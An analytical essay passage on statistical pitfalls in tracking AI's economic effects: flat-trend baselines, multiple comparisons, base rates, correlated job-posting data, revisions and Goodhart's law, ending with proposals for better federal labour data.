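A real value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulated range counts as strong evidence, and one from the 80th up to the 95th counts as mild evidence. A value between the 20th and 80th percentiles is neutral, and one at or below the 20th counts as contradictory evidence.

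A one-year average smooths out noise but delays the alarm. If growth normally averages 2% a year and its one-year average has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95th percentile is about 4.5%. If growth jumped to 6% in January and stayed there, the one-year average would be 3% after one quarter, 4% after two and 5% after three. The strong rating would come in late October, when the government published the third-quarter figure.

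The tracker would easily detect an extreme change but would probably miss a small one. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the US economy up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, so several series would go far beyond the 95th percentile. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. On the assumptions above, an extra half point would produce a strong rating for output growth in about 10% of years, compared with 5% if AI had no effect. A neutral rating is therefore good evidence against explosive growth but almost no evidence against modest gains.

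### Why a steady rise counts as strong evidence

Holding the trend flat at its 2010 value greatly affects any series that was already rising. Suppose a share rises by 0.2 points every year, from 30% in 2010 to 33.2% in 2026, and normally varies with a standard deviation of one point. Leaving aside the logit and the uncertainty in the trend, the rating depends on the trend assumed after 2010.

| | Trend held at its 2010 value | Trend extended to 2026 |
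|---|---|---|
| Centre of the simulated range | 30.0% | 33.2% |
| 80th percentile | 30.8% | 34.0% |
| 95th percentile | 31.6% | 34.8% |
| Rating for a value of 33.2% | Strong | Neutral |

Nothing changed in this series between 2010 and 2026. It passed the 95th percentile of the flat version in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. The choice of 2010 also matters because holding the trend at its 2019 value of 31.8% would make the rating mild.

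The lab did this deliberately. It wanted a series that had been falling to climb back before counting it as evidence, and it also counts the continuation of an old rise as evidence. That is reasonable for Nordhaus's question, because the theory predicts a long climb in capital's share of income, which could have started before chatbots appeared. The approach is much less suited to early warning of AI effects. Both of July's strong ratings went to series that the lab's own notes describe as continuing their historical upward trends. Other causes, such as the growing market power of large companies, could have raised capital's share over the same years.

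The mild rating for information equipment may be more informative than either strong one. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, this equipment's share of the business equipment stock fell from 2000 to 2015 and then recovered to its early-2000s level, so the rating reflects a real change of direction. Data centre spending has probably contributed to the recovery, but that is evidence of the buildout and only weak evidence of whether firms are replacing workers.

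A second published rating for each series, measured against its old trend extended forward, would be an easy improvement. A series that was strong on both ratings would have risen faster than its own history predicts.

### Twelve chances to be wrong

If nothing unusual were happening and the model were right, each series would still have a 5% chance of a strong rating. If the twelve series were also independent, the chance of at least one strong rating would be

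1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

So almost half of all readings would include at least one false strong rating, and about 12% would include two or more. If each year's twelve ratings were independent of the previous year's, the chance of at least one false strong rating within five years would be 95%.

The usual correction is to raise the cut-off for each series. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5%, all twelve would need a cut-off at about the 99.6th percentile instead of the 95th. Weaker real effects would then go unnoticed.

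The mild ratings seem to point the other way. By chance, we would expect 2.4 of the twelve series to be at or above the 80th percentile, but six were in July. If the series were independent, six or more would occur only about 2% of the time. The flat trend tests whether the economy has changed since 2010, and this result is fairly good evidence that it has, but poor evidence about AI.

The series are far from independent. A jump in output also raises labour productivity growth, and usually total factor productivity growth. Electricity generation accounts for much of energy consumption. Software appears in two of the shares. If the series within each of the table's five groups always moved together, there would be five chances of a false alarm instead of twelve, and the probability of at least one would fall to 23%.

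But related series also produce false alarms at the same time. If each of three growth series has a 1 in 20 chance of being rated strong by accident, the chance that all three are is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent and 1 in 20 if they always move together. Three strong growth ratings in the same month from closely related series would therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one, even though they would look overwhelming.

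Agreement between separate studies can be misleading for the same reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, found that AI's effects on jobs and productivity were small so far and that the recent pickup in productivity probably had older causes. This fits the tracker's neutral ratings for productivity. But both presumably rely on much the same official accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

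### What one alarm is worth

How much an alarm should change anyone's mind depends on how likely the event was beforehand, which statisticians call the base rate. Suppose an automation wave is starting in 100 of 1,000 situations like today's, and an indicator goes off in 80% of the real waves and 30% of the other cases. It would go off 350 times, and 80 of those alarms, about 23%, would be real.

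| | Wave starting | No wave | Chance of a wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| After one alarm | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| After a second, independent alarm | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| After a third, independent alarm | 51 | 24 | 68% |

When an indicator that catches four out of five waves raises an alarm, the odds are still more than three to one against a wave. Cases without a wave are so much more common that even a modest false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms. If a second, equally good indicator doesn't go off, the chance of a wave drops to 8%, lower than before either indicator was checked.

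Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching every wave. If an indicator misses half of all waves but goes off in only 5% of the other cases, a single alarm would raise the chance of a wave from 10% to 53%.

Researchers can estimate a rule's false-alarm rate by running it over past years without an automation wave, but they can't estimate its hit rate because no such wave has happened yet. The 80% hit rate is therefore a guess, and so is the 10% starting probability of a wave. Writing these guesses down is still better than leaving them out, because anyone who treats an alarm as decisive is implicitly assuming that false alarms are very rare or that a wave was already likely.

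### One set of advertisements, two studies

The second alarm in the table raises the chance to 44% only if the two alarms would be wrong for different reasons. The New York Fed's economists and the Dallas Fed's Dodini and Smith both found that postings in exposed occupations had fallen behind. Both used Lightcast's database and exposure scores based on Anthropic's data, so a flaw in either source could have affected both findings.

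If the fall had a cause other than AI, such as companies hiring too many programmers in 2021, it would appear in the same advertisements whichever team studied them. Suppose the second study repeats a false alarm 80% of the time and confirms a real one 90% of the time. A second positive result then raises the chance of a wave only from 23% to 25%. At least six of the AI-related studies of job postings use Lightcast's data, so treating them as independent would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

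Payroll records make a better second source, because an employer's wage bill doesn't depend on how it advertises. Some overlap remains, though, because the ADP study of young workers and the study of postings by the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet both used Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Nearly all such scores rely on O\*NET's lists of tasks. O\*NET's sample for an occupation averages only 71 observations, and some of the data date from 2006, according to Beech (2026) in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation.

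Datasets can also respond to the same outside cause. A rise in interest rates could cut hiring in exposed occupations and push the tracker's real-rate series towards "strong". An analyst would then have two alarms from unrelated sources, even though AI caused neither.

Separate data agree more convincingly on when the slowdown began. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the Economic Innovation Group, notes that Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's job advertisements, while Frank and colleagues used unemployment insurance claims and career profiles from another company, Revelio. Both found that exposed jobs began to decline before ChatGPT's release, so a quirk in one company's database can't explain the result.

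### Requiring several groups to agree

A sensible way to combine indicators is to group related series and raise an alarm only when several groups signal a wave. The figures below assume five independent groups. Each group signals in half of real waves and in 5% of other cases, and the chance of a wave before any group signals is 10%.

| Rule | Waves detected | False alarms | Chance of a wave after an alarm |
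|---|---|---|---|
| At least one group | 97% | 23% | 32% |
| At least two groups | 81% | 2.3% | 80% |
| At least three groups | 50% | 0.1% | 98% |

Requiring signals from two groups cuts false alarms by a factor of ten and loses only about a sixth of the detections. Requiring three raises the chance of a wave after an alarm to 98%, but it misses half of the waves, and the 98% depends heavily on the groups being independent. If a strong economy sets off the growth, energy and interest-rate groups together in 2% of ordinary years, the chance falls to 68% for the two-group rule and 72% for the three-group rule. The three-group rule then gains only four percentage points while missing many more waves.

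The two-group rule would have triggered an alarm in July, since one series in the capital-income group and one in the information-capital group had strong ratings. The 80% in the table wouldn't apply, because it is based on a 5% false-alarm rate for each group, and a series that was already rising will give a false alarm nearly every time if the trend is held flat. Extending the trend instead would bring the rate back close to 5%.

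### Hindsight, revisions and watched firms

Analysts can also create false alarms by choosing their indicators after seeing the data. Someone who looks at 20 unrelated series and reports only the one that moved has a 64% chance of finding a "strong" signal when nothing is happening. Google Flu Trends was an extreme case because its designers chose 45 searches from 50 million. The tracker is partly protected because five of its series follow from tests that Nordhaus published in 2021, but the lab chose the other seven, and all the cut-offs, after seeing the data.

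To limit false alarms, analysts should write down the series, threshold and deadline before the data arrive, and then report every result, including indicators that never crossed their thresholds. A threshold chosen to fit an earlier episode should count only for later episodes.

Revisions cause false alarms when an indicator crosses a threshold on the first estimate and drops back in the final figure. With the growth assumptions above, the threshold for a mild rating is about 3.3%. If the first estimate is 3.4% and revisions typically move it by half a point, there is roughly a 40% chance that the final figure will be below the threshold. Academic estimates also change. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues updated their paper in August 2026, their ADP estimate for the most exposed young workers, controlling for shocks to each firm, more than halved.

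Researchers can guard against revisions by saving each vintage of the data and testing their rules on the figures available at the time. They can also wait for an alarm to survive one revision before treating it as real, though this adds a few months' delay. When an agency rewrites a survey question, it could ask a random half of firms the old version for a few rounds and the rest the new one. Researchers could then measure how much the new wording changed the answers, which they don't know for the jump that followed the Census Bureau's change to its AI question in 2025.

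Firms may also change what they report once people start watching it. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable when people start to use it as a target. AI-attributed job cuts are the obvious example, because investors may reward companies for naming AI as the cause. If laws like the one proposed in New York made naming AI expensive, companies would stop doing it, and the count of these cuts could collapse while automation sped up.

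Job advertisements can be distorted in a similar way. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18% to 22% of online listings were ghost jobs, which the employer never meant to fill. If the share rose from 18% to 22% while the number of real vacancies stayed the same, total postings would rise by 5%. That is about twice the size of the fall that Dodini and Smith attributed to AI in Texas in 2025.

The best defence is to rely on records that firms keep for another purpose and would find costly to falsify, such as payroll taxes and invoices. When only the firm can answer a question, statistical agencies can collect the answer in confidence and publish totals, so that investors and regulators don't see what any one company said. It also helps to ask firms for facts and let researchers work out the causes. Goldschlag warns that the longer firms use AI, the harder they will find it to say how it has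 affected their staffing, because they will have changed so much else.

### Proposals for better official data

Private companies can also stop publishing at any time, and their methods are often secret. Goldschlag therefore argues for improving the official system and makes eleven proposals that mostly build on records the government already has. Beech's brief identifies many of the same gaps. The table shows the proposals most relevant to early warning.

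| Gap | Proposal | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Official records linking workers to employers don't include occupations | Add them from tax returns or state wage records | Which jobs are growing or shrinking, from millions of records |
| Data on firms' AI use are separate from data on their workers | Link the Census Bureau's AI surveys to the employment records | Whether firms that use AI hire less |
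| Detailed hiring data arrive months late | Add the National Directory of New Hires | New hires within weeks |
| Surveys show whether a firm uses AI but little about how much | Match AI developers' customer records to official data | Employment and productivity by intensity of AI use |
| The monthly survey of job openings doesn't ask about AI | Add a question on AI use | Hires, quits and layoffs at firms that use AI |

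Linking the AI surveys to employment records would probably help most. Researchers could then run the Danish test, which compares workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that didn't, on a far larger group of American firms. Beech points out that the Census Bureau already holds both datasets. The main weakness is that only 10% to 15% of the firms that receive the Business Trends and Outlook Survey answer it, and those that do may differ from the rest.

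If the official records included occupations, they could be used to check ADP's. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations, and US tax returns ask for them. For early warning, agencies still seem to need partnerships with payroll companies, although Goldschlag thinks adding occupations would remove that need. Goldschlag puts the publication lag for official data at about three quarters, and even Beech's figure of four to six months is much longer than ADP's lag. The official data would be most useful for showing whether a decline in ADP's sample was real.

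The directory of new hires could provide timely data. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and the states pass the records on at least twice a month. Because AI seems to reduce jobs mainly by slowing hiring, a nearly complete count of hires by occupation would be the best official signal of an automation wave. Linking these records would take legal agreements and careful checking.

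Goldschlag suggests that the job openings survey could also ask how many hires and departures were due to AI, but concedes that the answers would be useful only for a while. New York's empty checkbox suggests that they might be unreliable from the start. Asking just whether the firm uses AI would be safer, though the survey covers only about 16,000 workplaces and doesn't record occupations.

None of this would help to detect a capability jump, since even the proposed data-sharing agreements with AI developers would cover only their customers.

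Lawmakers have shown some interest in tracking AI's effects on jobs. Congress used the 2026 budget to call on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to do this, and nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). In June, three senators introduced *S. 4742* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill to authorise new data collection. Beech's brief is the first of three, and the other two will make recommendations.

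Funding may be the bigger obstacle. The American Statistical Association calculates that eight federal statistical agencies have lost at least 18% of their purchasing power since 2009. The administration has asked for substantial further cuts at most agencies in 2027, which may force them to choose between adding questions about AI and keeping the surveys they already run.
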